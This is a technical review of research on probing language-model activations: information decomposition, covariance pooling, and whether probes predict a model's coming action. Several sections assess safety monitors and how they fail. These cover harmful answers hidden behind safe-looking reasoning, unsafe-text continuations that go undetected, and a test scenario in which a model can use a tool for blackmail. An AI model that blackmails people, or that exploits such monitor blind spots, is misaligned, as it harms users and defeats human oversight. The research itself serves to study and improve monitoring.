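It is less clear how much the path contributes. The activation before the answer marker gave 0.81 on its own, and adding the last change gained only 0.02, while the best-layer result varied by about 0.04 between three training runs. Most of the signal was already in a single activation, as one would expect if later activations summarise earlier ones. Sun and colleagues, however, say that correctness depends on how the model reaches its final state as well as on the state itself.

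The classifier also depended on the format of the solutions. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.60 on GSM8K solutions that the model wrote without instructions about layout, which is lower than the AUROC from using the number of steps as the predictor on the original format. The classifier's AUROC was 0.73 on MATH problems and 0.64 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

The researchers also moved an activation back towards the average path of correct solutions when it was too far from it. Accuracy on six-step problems rose from 75.4% to 83.0%, but accuracy on problems with five or fewer steps hardly changed. This suggests that the activations along the path affect the answer. But the method moves the activation at each step towards that step's average, so it doesn't test whether the order of the steps matters.

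### Does the written text already contain the signal?

By the time a model reaches the answer marker, it has usually written out the whole calculation. A probe that does well at this point may be detecting a mistake already visible in the text. Sun and colleagues compared their classifier with step counts and measures of the model's confidence, but not with a classifier that takes the text as input.

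In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) measured how much the text of a chain of thought contributes. They cut chains at fixed percentages of their length, gave each partial chain to the same model or another, and recorded the probability of each multiple-choice answer. They used three Qwen3 models and two open models from OpenAI.

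Accuracy and commitment to one answer rose as the models received more of the chain, mainly because of its relevant content. Extra length and a generic reasoning style explained little. The text therefore becomes more informative towards the end, which is also where Sun and colleagues' classifier worked best, so a probe's late improvement could come from what the model has written. Length could still help predict which answers are wrong, because this finding only concerns how the text helps a model answer.

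The method of Ballon and colleagues would also make a good baseline for a probe trajectory. At each cut, one could ask a second model to predict the answer from the text alone and compare its predictions with the probe's. If the probe consistently did better, its advantage would have to come from the first model's activations or from the probe's training.

A simpler check is whether the answer has already appeared in the text. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) records this for partial chains on mathematics problems. On one set of problems, many of the early improvements came before the correct answer appeared. *Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that probes can detect a model's final answer while the model is still writing its reasoning, and that stopping there saves up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of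 accuracy. So for part of a chain, activations may well indicate the answer before the text does. This supports reading a probe early, but doing so requires only the current score, not its course over time.

The shape of the score over time could still be useful. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) follows a model's probabilities for the possible answers and finds large differences between reasoning chains with the same endpoint. These differences help describe how a model reasons, but they can only improve a prediction of the answer if they also distinguish chains that end in different answers.

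Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared their probes with language models that read the chain of thought. On WildGuardMix's test set, the language models had AUROCs between 66 and 88 for predicting a harmful answer, while max-pooled probes trained on templates had AUROCs between 82 and 97. But the language models had no training examples and didn't see the prompt, which gave the probes an advantage.

In the most relevant cases, the chain of thought looks safe but the answer is harmful. There were 508 of these cases across eight combinations of model and dataset. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 5% of safe answers, the static probe detected 38.4% of these harmful answers and the trajectory classifier detected 42.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Both methods also used the prompt, and the request itself was harmful in the paper's two printed examples, so some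 of these detections may come from the request instead of the reasoning.

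## Do groups of units carry information that no single unit carries?

If a model encodes an upcoming action in a combination of units that can't be decoded with a weighted sum, a linear probe will miss it, whether we average the probe's scores or track them token by token.

Groups of units often carry more information than any one unit even though each unit carries some of it. In a distributed linear code, each unit carries a little of the information, and a linear probe adds it up. Suppose 100 units each have a mean that is 0.2 standard deviations higher before a refusal, and their noise is independent. A single unit then has an AUROC of about 0.56, while the sum of all 100 reaches about 0.92, because the difference in means grows 100-fold and the standard deviation of the noise only tenfold.

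Synergy, by contrast, is information that units carry only jointly, as in the XOR pattern. We need a way to measure it before we can ask how common it is in language models.

### Splitting information into parts

The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin flip. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that two sources carry about a target Y into four parts. Redundant information is available from either source, unique information comes from only one of them (which gives two parts, one for each source), and synergistic information requires both. The parts have to satisfy three equations:

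$$I(Y; X_1) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1$$

$$I(Y; X_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_2$$

$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

In the XOR case, each unit alone gives 0 bits about the class, and the two together give 1 bit. If no part can be negative, the first two equations make the redundant and unique parts 0, so the synergy is 1 bit.

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, give an example that contains three of the parts. The target is three coin flips. The first source contains the first flip, the second flip, and the XOR of the third flip with a random bit. The second source contains the second flip and the random bit. The first flip then gives one bit of information unique to the first source, the second gives one redundant bit, and the third gives one synergistic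 bit.

Linear probes can read some synergistic information. Suppose one unit carries a signal S plus noise N and another carries only N, where S and N are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A linear probe can recover S exactly by subtracting the second unit from the first.

| Values of the two units | First unit alone | Second unit alone | Both | Synergy | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
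| XOR of the units gives the label | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | No better than guessing |
| S + N and N | 0.5 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | Always right |

A linear probe can also read the synergy in Halder and colleagues' example. They describe 3x and 2y as synergistic about 3x + 2y, which is a weighted sum. So evidence of synergy in a model is not yet evidence that a linear probe misses anything.

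### A synergistic core in the middle layers

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for synergy in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Their units were attention heads, which move information between tokens. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead used experts, subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens. Each model wrote 100-token responses to prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. At every token, the researchers recorded the length of each head's output vector.

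For each pair of heads, the researchers measured how well the two current values together predicted both heads' values at the next token. Integrated information decomposition, an extension of PID to time series, divides this information into four parts (redundant, unique to the first head, unique to the second head, and synergistic) at both the current and the next token, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. They used two of these, the information that is synergistic at both times and the information that is redundant at both times. They averaged each head's scores over all its pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

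Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mostly redundant. All the model families showed this pattern, including the mixture-of-experts one. In Pythia-1B, which has published training checkpoints, the pattern was absent at the earliest steps and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

The ranks only compare heads within a model, so some head will always rank highest, and even a high-ranking head's interactions may contain more bits of redundancy than of synergy. The informative result is that the high ranks cluster in the middle layers.

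The researchers then tested whether these heads affect what the model writes. They switched off heads one by one, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. In all four models tested, the probabilities changed more than when they switched off heads in random order. They also added noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads. This lowered accuracy on MATH, the set of competition problems, much more than adding noise to random heads did, and adding noise to the redundant heads lowered it least.

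A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs for each. After reinforcement learning on MATH, updating the synergistic half gave the best accuracy, about 1.4 standard deviations above the random half and 5.0 above the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the three choices didn't differ significantly.

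Depth could also explain these results, because the middle layers could matter more for mathematics regardless of how synergistic their heads are. The synergistic heads are mostly in those layers, while the redundant ones are in the early and late layers and the random ones are spread throughout the model. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

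### What the pair scores measure

A score for pairs can't detect a pattern that needs three units. If the label depends on whether an odd number of three units are on, each pair carries 0 bits about the label, while all three together carry 1 bit. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, say the synergistic core has the same limitation because it reflects only pairwise interactions. A full decomposition is impractical for a language model, which has hundreds or thousands of heads, because the number of parts grows from 4 for two units to 18 for three, 166 for four and almost 8 million for six.

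Recording only the length of each head's output also discards its direction, which carries most of the information. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have length 5, so a head that pushes the model towards refusing in one text and equally strongly towards complying in another would get the same value in both. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues list this simplification among their limitations.

The amount of synergy also depends on the definition of redundancy, because the three equations have four unknowns. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 proposed approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Several properties that researchers want in a definition are mutually incompatible.

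The disagreement can affect simple cases. If two heads have values that are independent coin flips, and each head keeps its value at the next token, then together they carry 2 bits about their joint future. Intuitively, each head contributes 1 unique bit. But as Liardi and colleagues explain, Williams and Beer's original measure counts 1 bit as redundant, even though the heads are independent. This leaves no unique information, and the other bit counts as synergy. The definition that Halder and colleagues use gives 2 unique bits and no synergy.

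The methods section of the synergistic-core paper specifies Williams and Beer's measure. Riedl and Rosas describe the same study as using a different measure, which sets the redundancy to the smaller of I(Y; X₁) and I(Y; X₂). That measure would also find 1 bit of synergy here. The study's scores divide up the future as well as the past, so this example doesn't directly show an error in them. Still, the middle-layer heads might rank high partly because their values are steady and unrelated, which is nearly the opposite of working together. Repeating the ranking with a definition that handles independent sources differently would be a useful check.

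A bigger problem for predicting actions is that these scores measure the information two heads carry about their own next values, not about the model's output. Two heads could predict each other's activity perfectly and still be unrelated to the answer. The tests that add noise or remove heads show that the heads affect the output, but removing a head also removes its unique and redundant information, so the tests can't show that the joint pattern mattered.

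PID can take the model's answer as its target. Halder and colleagues do this with consecutive steps of written reasoning as the sources, to detect repetitive steps. A direct test for synergy that predicts actions would use heads or neurons as the sources and the coming action as the target. It should then compare the result with a linear probe on the same units, since the probe may already capture much of the synergy.

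### Points on a circle

Some features need more than one dimension even though no XOR is involved. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, in order, with Sunday next to Monday. In an idealised version, day k (counting Monday as 0) has the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

A linear probe's threshold is a straight line, which cuts this circle into two arcs. The probe can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

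Averaging also loses information because the points partly cancel. If a text mentions every day equally often, the coordinates average to exactly (0, 0), the centre of the circle. The average of Monday and Thursday lies in the same direction from the centre as the average of Tuesday and Wednesday, but at a distance of only 0.22 instead of 0.90. So the average for a text about Monday and Thursday looks like a weaker version of the average for a text about Tuesday and Wednesday.

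Unlike dilution, this cancellation happens even if every token carries a strong signal. Its practical effect is hard to judge, since the circle is only a small part of the activation. Other directions may identify each day separately, and averaging would preserve that information.

Averages of the squares and products of coordinates can distinguish texts that have the same average activation. For example, if the months are points on a circle, January and July are opposite each other, so they average to the centre, and so do April and October. But if January has the coordinates (1, 0), the square of the first coordinate averages 1 for January and July and 0 for April and October.

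### Probes that average products

Covariance probes use such products. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* introduced them in 2026 for models trained on DNA. With the N activations of a text as the rows of a matrix X, the probe computes

$$M = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^\top (XR), \qquad s = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}M_{ij} + b$$

L and R are learned matrices that each reduce an activation from D coordinates to k numbers. At every token, the probe multiplies each of the k numbers from L by each of the k from R. It then averages each of the k² products over the tokens and takes a weighted sum of the averages.

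Goodfire gives the example of proteins that bind to a strand of RNA only if a certain sequence lies exactly on a loop in the strand. Suppose one coordinate is 1 where the sequence occurs and another is 1 where there is a loop. If the sequence and loop coincide, two tokens might have the values (1, 1) and (0, 0). If they don't, the values might be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, but the product of the coordinates averages 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second.

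Strictly speaking, M is not a covariance, because the probe doesn't subtract the average activation first. Writing μ for the average activation and Σ for the ordinary covariance matrix, the quantity that the probe compresses is

$$\frac{1}{N}X^\top X = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$$

The second term, the product of the averages, helps in the version of the XOR pattern where every token of a text has the same combination. The activations don't vary within such a text, so Σ is 0 in both classes, but the product of the two units is still 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The term also makes a good result harder to interpret, because the probe can improve by multiplying coordinates of the average activation, without using how the tokens vary. Where a text's tokens lie close together, as in the fine-tuned encoders that Hara and colleagues measured, the probe may rely mostly on these products. Training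 a second probe on the products of the averages alone would show how much Σ adds.

Like the mean, covariance probes ignore token order. They also have far more weights. For D = 4,096 and k = 64, a covariance probe has about 528,000 weights, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe on the average, so the controls for memorisation matter more.

In Goodfire's tests on a DNA model, covariance pooling explained 52.9% more of the variance in 39 measured signals than mean pooling did, and its AUROC for gene functions was 8.4% higher. Goodfire describes these as small-scale checks of its own method. DNA may also suit the method unusually well, because a gene's function often depends on which features occur together.

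### Covariance probes on forecasts

The gains on language models look smaller. Sarfati and colleagues compared mean, attention and covariance pooling for predicting whether a model's forecast of a news event would prove correct. They tested two general models (GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air) and EF-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained for forecasting. They measured AUROC and calibration error, the average gap between a stated probability and how often forecasts with that probability came true.

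| Model | Source of the confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Mean-pooled probe, layer 28 | 0.768 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Covariance probe, layer 26 | 0.790 | not given |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Model's stated probability | 0.669 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Attention probe, layer 18 | 0.783 | 0.102 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Model's stated probability | 0.691 | 0.255 |
| EF-8B | Covariance probe, layer 21 | 0.76 | 0.044 |
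| EF-8B | Model's stated probability | 0.76 | 0.093 |

On GLM-4.7-Flash, replacing the mean with covariance pooling raised the AUROC by 0.022, while using any probe instead of the model's stated probability raised it by about 0.1. The test set had 2,960 answers to only about 300 questions, so a difference of 0.022 could well be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it could come from the probe's extra weights or the products of averages.

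On EF-8B, covariance probes ranked forecasts best across the layers and reading points the researchers tried. Attention probes ranked them almost as well but were persistently overconfident, so the covariance probe's clearest advantage was in calibration. That advantage could come from how each design trains as much as from what information it reads.

For mathematics, by contrast, the probes Sarfati and colleagues selected read a single token, just before the final answer. They reached AUROCs of 0.894 on the original Qwen3-8B and 0.929 on a version trained for better calibration. A last-token probe can't use variation across tokens, so the model's information about its own correctness was largely available in one activation.

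One part of the forecasting study examined the model's behaviour rather than its correctness. In 1,792 cases, the researchers removed real news articles from the prompt or inserted misleading ones, then compared the change in a probe's score with the change in the model's stated probability. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. Of the 460 removals that clearly changed the forecast, 107 produced no change in the written reasoning beyond normal variation. In 78.5% of those 107, the probe's score still moved in the same direction as the forecast. This suggests that activations can reveal influences on an output that don't appear in the written reasoning. But the probe was an attention probe, so the result isn't evidence of a joint pattern across units.

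### How tokens vary together when a model selects an answer

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured covariance between tokens instead of units. For the activations H of a prompt with T tokens at one layer, he subtracted the average activation from every token and computed

$$C = \frac{1}{D}\tilde{H}\tilde{H}^\top$$

where H̃ is what remains after the subtraction. Each entry of this T × T token covariance map shows how similarly two tokens deviate from the average, so one can see, for instance, how strongly two answer options are related. Because the average is gone, the map contains only information that mean pooling discards.

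To summarise a map, Eliasof used its effective rank. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variance along the map's main directions, the effective rank is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, and shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The covariance matrix of the units has the same shares, because H̃H̃ᵀ and H̃ᵀH̃ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a low effective rank also means that the units vary together along only a few directions.

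Eliasof studied 14 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. In all 14, the effective rank fell to a minimum after the early layers and rose again later. The maps from the late layers varied with the type of task. The context was strongly related to the options for yes-or-no questions, while the options were more strongly related to one another in tests of knowledge. Eliasof concludes that a model first compresses the prompt and then compares the options.

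The order of the layers fits this account. When Eliasof read the model's preferred option from intermediate layers, accuracy peaked well after the minimum in effective rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum came about 11% of the way through the layers and the peak about 74%. But 11% is not near the middle of the network, and a single token with an unusually large activation could produce a low effective rank on its own. Eliasof reports that the size of activations affects the maps' values more than the position of the minimum, which makes the single-token explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

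He also intervened on two models. He replaced one answer option with another of the same length, and copied only the activations at that option's tokens into a run on the original prompt. When he did this near the minimum, the model switched to the replacement in about one in ten cases. Those activations evidently influence the choice, but copying replaces them entirely, including their average. In another experiment, he kept only the strongest directions of the map at one layer. This disturbed the relations between options in later layers more when he did it near the minimum than three layers before or after, but this result measures the effect on the geometry of those layers, not on the answer.

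The maps were not the best summary for prediction either. In a comparison on the same benchmark, the effective rank of the activations themselves best predicted a model's capability, and a measure based on the angles between tokens transferred best to new types of task. What remains after subtracting the average is clearly organised around the options, but these experiments don't show that it predicts the model's choice better than the average does.

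## Do probes predict the coming action or describe the situation?

Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests about weapons and 10% of requests about cooking, and a test set contains equally many of both. A probe that only recognises the topic gives every weapons request a score of 1 and every cooking request a score of 0. Its AUROC for predicting refusals is 0.90. When each refused request is paired with each answered one, the refused request scores higher in 81% of pairs and ties in 18%, and ties count half. Among weapons requests alone, the probe's AUROC is 0.50 because they all get the same score.

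Richer pooling doesn't solve this problem and may even hide it. If a mean-pooled probe identifies the topic 80% of the time, its AUROC for refusals is 0.74. An attention probe that always identifies the topic raises this to 0.90. The attention probe would find information about the topic that the average misses, but neither probe could predict which weapons requests the model will refuse. Text baselines and held-out sources catch some of these cases. Comparing examples where the situation is the same but the action differs is a more direct check.

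### Three monitors tested before the action

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether readouts of a model's activations can warn of a harmful text or tool call before the model produces it. They tried three methods, each on a different family of models, and all three fell short.

The direction tested on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct perfectly separates a fine-tuned version of the model from the original (AUROC 1.000). But the score didn't cross its alarm threshold in any of 143 audited contexts just before the assistant's turn. It also stayed below the threshold in all 342 cases where the reply already began with unsafe text and the model continued in the same way. If those 342 cases are independent, the true detection rate is probably below 1%. A direction built from two sets of weights can pick up any difference between them, and most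 of what this one picked up apparently had little to do with the next action. The unsafe cases might still score slightly higher than safe ones, but counting alarms wouldn't show that.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes used the last token of such an unsafe opening. They identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

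The small gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the probe is weak, because the gain depends on how common each outcome is. If the scores are normally distributed and three quarters of the cases have the same outcome, an AUROC of 0.80 improves accuracy by only 4 or 5 points, compared with about 22 points if the outcomes are equally common. The transfer results are stronger evidence against the probe. Probes trained on one domain and tested on another showed no gain in five of the six combinations. If the model continues unsafe text more often in some domains than in others, a probe could achieve part of the 0.801 AUROC just by recognising the domain.

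The last test projected Gemma-3-27B-IT's activations onto vectors that represent emotions, in a scenario where the model can use a tool for blackmail. The projections made sense semantically. The researchers then compared two prompts that are identical up to a certain token. The activations before that token were indistinguishable, necessarily, because an activation in such a model depends only on the current and earlier tokens. No pooling rule can change this. Any difference between the two prompts' scores must begin where the inputs differ, and may be a response to the differing input rather than a sign of a decision.

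Steering with the emotion vectors also looked less specific when compared with steering along unrelated learned directions, such as those for cats, weather, sports and geography. These directions are stricter controls than random vectors.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Running a model several times from the same prompt is one way to keep the situation fixed, because the runs can differ only through the tokens the model samples and what happens afterwards. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs to study AI agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools. Most of the data come from programming tasks that the same model attempted several times.

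Researchers usually calculate one AUROC over all runs of all tasks. This pooled value is a weighted average of two others:

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

A_within is the AUROC over pairs of failed and successful runs of the same task by the same model, A_cross is the AUROC over all other pairs, and w is the share of pairs that are of the first kind. In these data, w was at most 0.00068, so raising a monitor's A_within from 0.5 to 1 would raise its pooled AUROC by at most 0.00034.

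To show how well task difficulty alone can predict failure, the researchers scored each run only by how often the same model had failed the same task. On 80,036 runs of a coding agent called SWE-agent, this "difficulty oracle" had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, although it used no information from the run itself. Its AUROC within a task is exactly 0.500, because all attempts at the task get the same score. A released monitor, EarlyEval, reached up to 0.72 on another dataset before the agent had done anything.

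The researchers then tested activations from two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. They trained linear probes on the last token's activations at four layers, after one, three, five and ten of the agent's turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of turn and layer, with an AUROC of 0.551 on Qwen, remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

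A broken pipeline would also give values near 0.5, so the researchers tested the pipeline with an artificial feature that encoded the outcome. The probe reached 1.000 with this feature, while noise and shuffled labels gave results near chance. Probes on the real activations could also identify the code repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and predict the length of the run almost exactly. On Laguna, three simple measures of length beat the best activation probe's pooled AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09 at every checkpoint, but scored only 0.502 to 0.503 within a task.

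These results don't rule out a weak signal. With 142 usable tasks for Laguna, the test would probably have detected a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more, but could easily have missed one of 0.53. The probes were also linear and used a single token, so they could have missed a brief signal in an earlier turn or a joint pattern across units. For comparison, when the researchers replayed recorded runs under a fixed budget, stopping unpromising runs early became worthwhile only at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

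Among 63,657 SWE-agent runs of at least ten turns, scores for predictors based on the visible record rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On a dataset from a stronger coding model, scores stayed near 0.50 through 20 turns. Across 17 models in a third dataset, failures tended to be harder to predict for more capable models (rank correlation −0.662).

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also measured a leak that arises when a monitor gets a fixed fraction of each run, because the cutoff depends on the run's final length. A monitor called Automata had an AUROC of 0.630 when it got the first quarter of each run, but 0.566 when it got a fixed number of turns of about the same length. Final length alone gave 0.614, so much of the monitor's early performance probably came from this leak. The same leak could affect the early predictions of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, which used the first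 5% of a chain of thought.

Their findings agree with Bulut's work on written reasoning, which they cite. Bulut also found that a strong pooled result from activations fell to near chance when the comparison was within a single problem. By contrast, Ruan and colleagues reported that probes could predict an agent's failure from its first round. Task difficulty might explain that result, though the settings differ.

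A probe with a within-task AUROC of 0.5 may still do more than describe the situation. Suppose two tasks look equally hard to any reader, but one model nearly always fails one of them. A probe that told the tasks apart would be action-predictive because it had found something about the model, but it would still score 0.5 within each task. Comparing a probe with a good predictor that uses only the text can show whether the probe has found the model's habits or just the task's difficulty.

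### Moves in a grid world

Some experiments do find a coming action in the activations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map with walls and a goal. The model had to reach the goal one move at a time. The researchers recorded activations at three tokens just before the model's reasoning and at three just after it, and trained decoders to predict its next ten moves. For the next move alone, the accuracy was:

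| Decoder | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 45.5% | 50.6% |
| Two layers | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Random guess | 25% | 25% |

Both decoders clearly beat a random guess. But the one-layer decoder is a small transformer with eight attention heads, not a linear probe. It normalises the activations and weights them by attention, and both steps are nonlinear, so the table can't show how much a linear readout misses.

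Extra processing does seem to help after reasoning, where the gap is 16 points. Before reasoning, the smaller decoder did 4 points better, but this could be chance, since with 300 test runs each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. A decoder with four layers brought no consistent improvement. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that the decoders don't work out the route themselves, because if they did, a larger one should do better. But with only 3,000 training runs, a larger decoder may have overfitted.

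One can also predict the model's moves from the map itself. In mazes with only one route to the goal, the model took the right step 66.6% of the time, and it did so more often in easier grids. A program that found the shortest path without looking at the model might therefore predict its moves about as well as the best decoder did. After reasoning, the text probably also contains the chosen move. By then the model assigns its next action a probability close to 1, so one could predict the action from the model's own output much more accurately than the decoder's 66.5%.

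Random guessing may also be too weak a baseline for longer sequences. Before the model reasoned, the two-layer decoder predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. But routes often contain straight stretches, so guessing the same direction five times would also beat 0.1%.

The study's linear comparison concerns the map. The researchers trained probes to say whether a given cell holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of cells and a nonlinear one for 75.7%. They conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly, but the probe's design could produce much of this gap. For each type of cell c, the linear probe computes

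$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c$$

where h is the activation and x and y are the cell's coordinates. No term combines h with x or y. Moving from one cell to the next changes the score by the same amount whatever the activation is, so the probe can't mark a different cell as the goal in each grid. It would fail even if two coordinates of h plainly stated where the goal was. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

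The model's mistakes are better evidence than its correct moves, because a shortest-path program can't predict the mistakes. The researchers calculated the best moves on the map that the nonlinear probe had decoded. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the decoded one. The probe may therefore capture the model's own mistaken picture of the grid. But if the decoded map put the agent in a slightly wrong place, some wrong moves would look right by accident, and the researchers give no figure for how often this would happen. Overall, the model's moves matched the real map (87%) a little better than the decoded one (83%).

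After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% to 60%, while the next move became easier to predict. This makes it less likely that the later decoders just derived the move from the map. However, when the researchers replaced activations at the probed tokens one layer at a time, the model's moves didn't change. They changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, at the grid tokens or the token just before the move.

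### Rhymes at the line break

*Where's the Plan?* provides clearer evidence about use. Linear probes trained on ordinary text predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than token frequencies did. The paper then tested probes on rhyming couplets, in which a model might follow a line ending in "fright" with one ending in "night". The second line's last word came, on average, eight tokens after the line break. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models tested, probes at the line break predicted this word much better than probes on ordinary text did at the same distance. They also predicted it better than probes at the first token of the second line, although that token is closer to the rhyme.

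The success has a simple possible explanation, which is that attention copies the sound of "fright" to the line break. A probe there could then narrow down the last word by reading the prompt, without any plan. To find out whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced the activations at one token with those from a run whose first line ended in a different sound, such as "fear". They counted how often the second line then rhymed with the new word. With all layers replaced at once, the results were:

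| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Qwen and Llama, a probe can read the rhyme at the line break, but changing it there has almost no effect on what the model writes. These models use the rhyme word's own position instead. Gemma-3-27B is the only one that switches to using the line break, at around layer 30. Replacing a single layer there worked up to 63% of the time, with a wide interval of 48% to 78% because the test used only five pairs of prompts. A larger steering experiment found the same pattern in all three models.

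Replacing the output of any single attention head in Gemma had no measurable effect, but replacing the output of five heads together brought the rate to 57%, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Redundancy would explain this as well as synergy would. If all five heads carry the original rhyme to the line break, changing one leaves four still carrying it.

### Answers before the reasoning ends

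In *Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire researchers trained probes to predict which of four options a reasoning model would finally choose, based on what it had written so far. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, an attention probe on DeepSeek-R1 was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe reached 31.9%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%.

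The 56-point gap is weaker evidence for richer pooling than it looks, because the linear probe used one token at a time and had to work at any position. The comparison shows that the answer isn't readable at every token. It gives no figure for a probe on the average of all the tokens so far, which might have done much better than 31.9%.

The probes could often predict the model's answer at the start of its reasoning, and did better than chance even while the model was still processing the question. On easy questions, though, the model usually picks the correct option, so a probe that detects the correct option will usually predict the model's choice too. Only questions that the model gets wrong can show whether a probe detects the model's choice or the correct option.

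The Goodfire researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning, and it named the answer much later than the probes did. But they had told it not to solve the question and to wait until the text leaned towards an answer. A capable model free to answer would probably have predicted most of the choices from the question alone. Interrupting DeepSeek-R1 and making it answer at once also worked about as well as the probe.

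On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's predictions improved gradually as the model reasoned, and predictions from reading the text improved at a similar rate. Here the written reasoning seems to contribute to the choice. In one MMLU-Redux example, the probe first predicted an answer that was correct for Python 2, then switched when the model identified the question as being about Python 3. The question hadn't changed, so the probe was tracking something specific to that run, though the text also showed the change.

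### How much is settled when the probe reads?

A model's answer can change from one sampled run to the next, so one can try to predict how often the model will repeat an answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran OLMo-3-7B-Think ten times on each prompt and trained networks to read one run and predict the share of the other runs that gave the same answer. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual shares.

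| What the researchers trained | Input | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy of OLMo | Whole run | 0.568 |
| The same network, starting from random weights | Whole run | 0.477 |
| Only a readout on top of the unchanged OLMo | Whole run | 0.475 |
| A full copy of OLMo | Prompt only | 0.348 |

The readout on the unchanged model is close to an attention probe. The network that started from random weights did equally well using only the text, without OLMo's weights or activations, so the probe's 0.475 isn't evidence of information beyond the text. Training the full copy gave a better result, but it also changed the activations, so this network is no longer a readout of the original model.

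Some of these correlations may arise because the probes detect which of three datasets a prompt belongs to. When Levy and colleagues trained on two of the datasets and tested on the other, the correlations fell to between 0.005 and 0.242. Further training on that dataset raised them to between 0.193 and 0.539.

In the example of the weapons and cooking requests, whether 0.90 is the best possible AUROC depends on whether the model's response to each prompt varies between runs. If every weapons request has a 90% chance of refusal and every cooking request a 10% chance, no probe on the prompt can score above 0.90, which the topic probe already reaches, because the remaining variation is random. If the model instead always refuses a fixed nine tenths of the weapons requests and a fixed tenth of the cooking requests, and always answers the others, a better probe could reach 1. The topic probe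 scores 0.90 in both cases, so we can distinguish them only by running each prompt repeatedly.

In the agent data, Laguna both succeeded and failed within ten attempts on 40.6% of its tasks, and Qwen did so on 34.8%. The true share of tasks that can go either way is probably higher, since an agent with a 90% chance of success has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. For these tasks, a probe that reads only the prompt can at best predict how often the agent fails.

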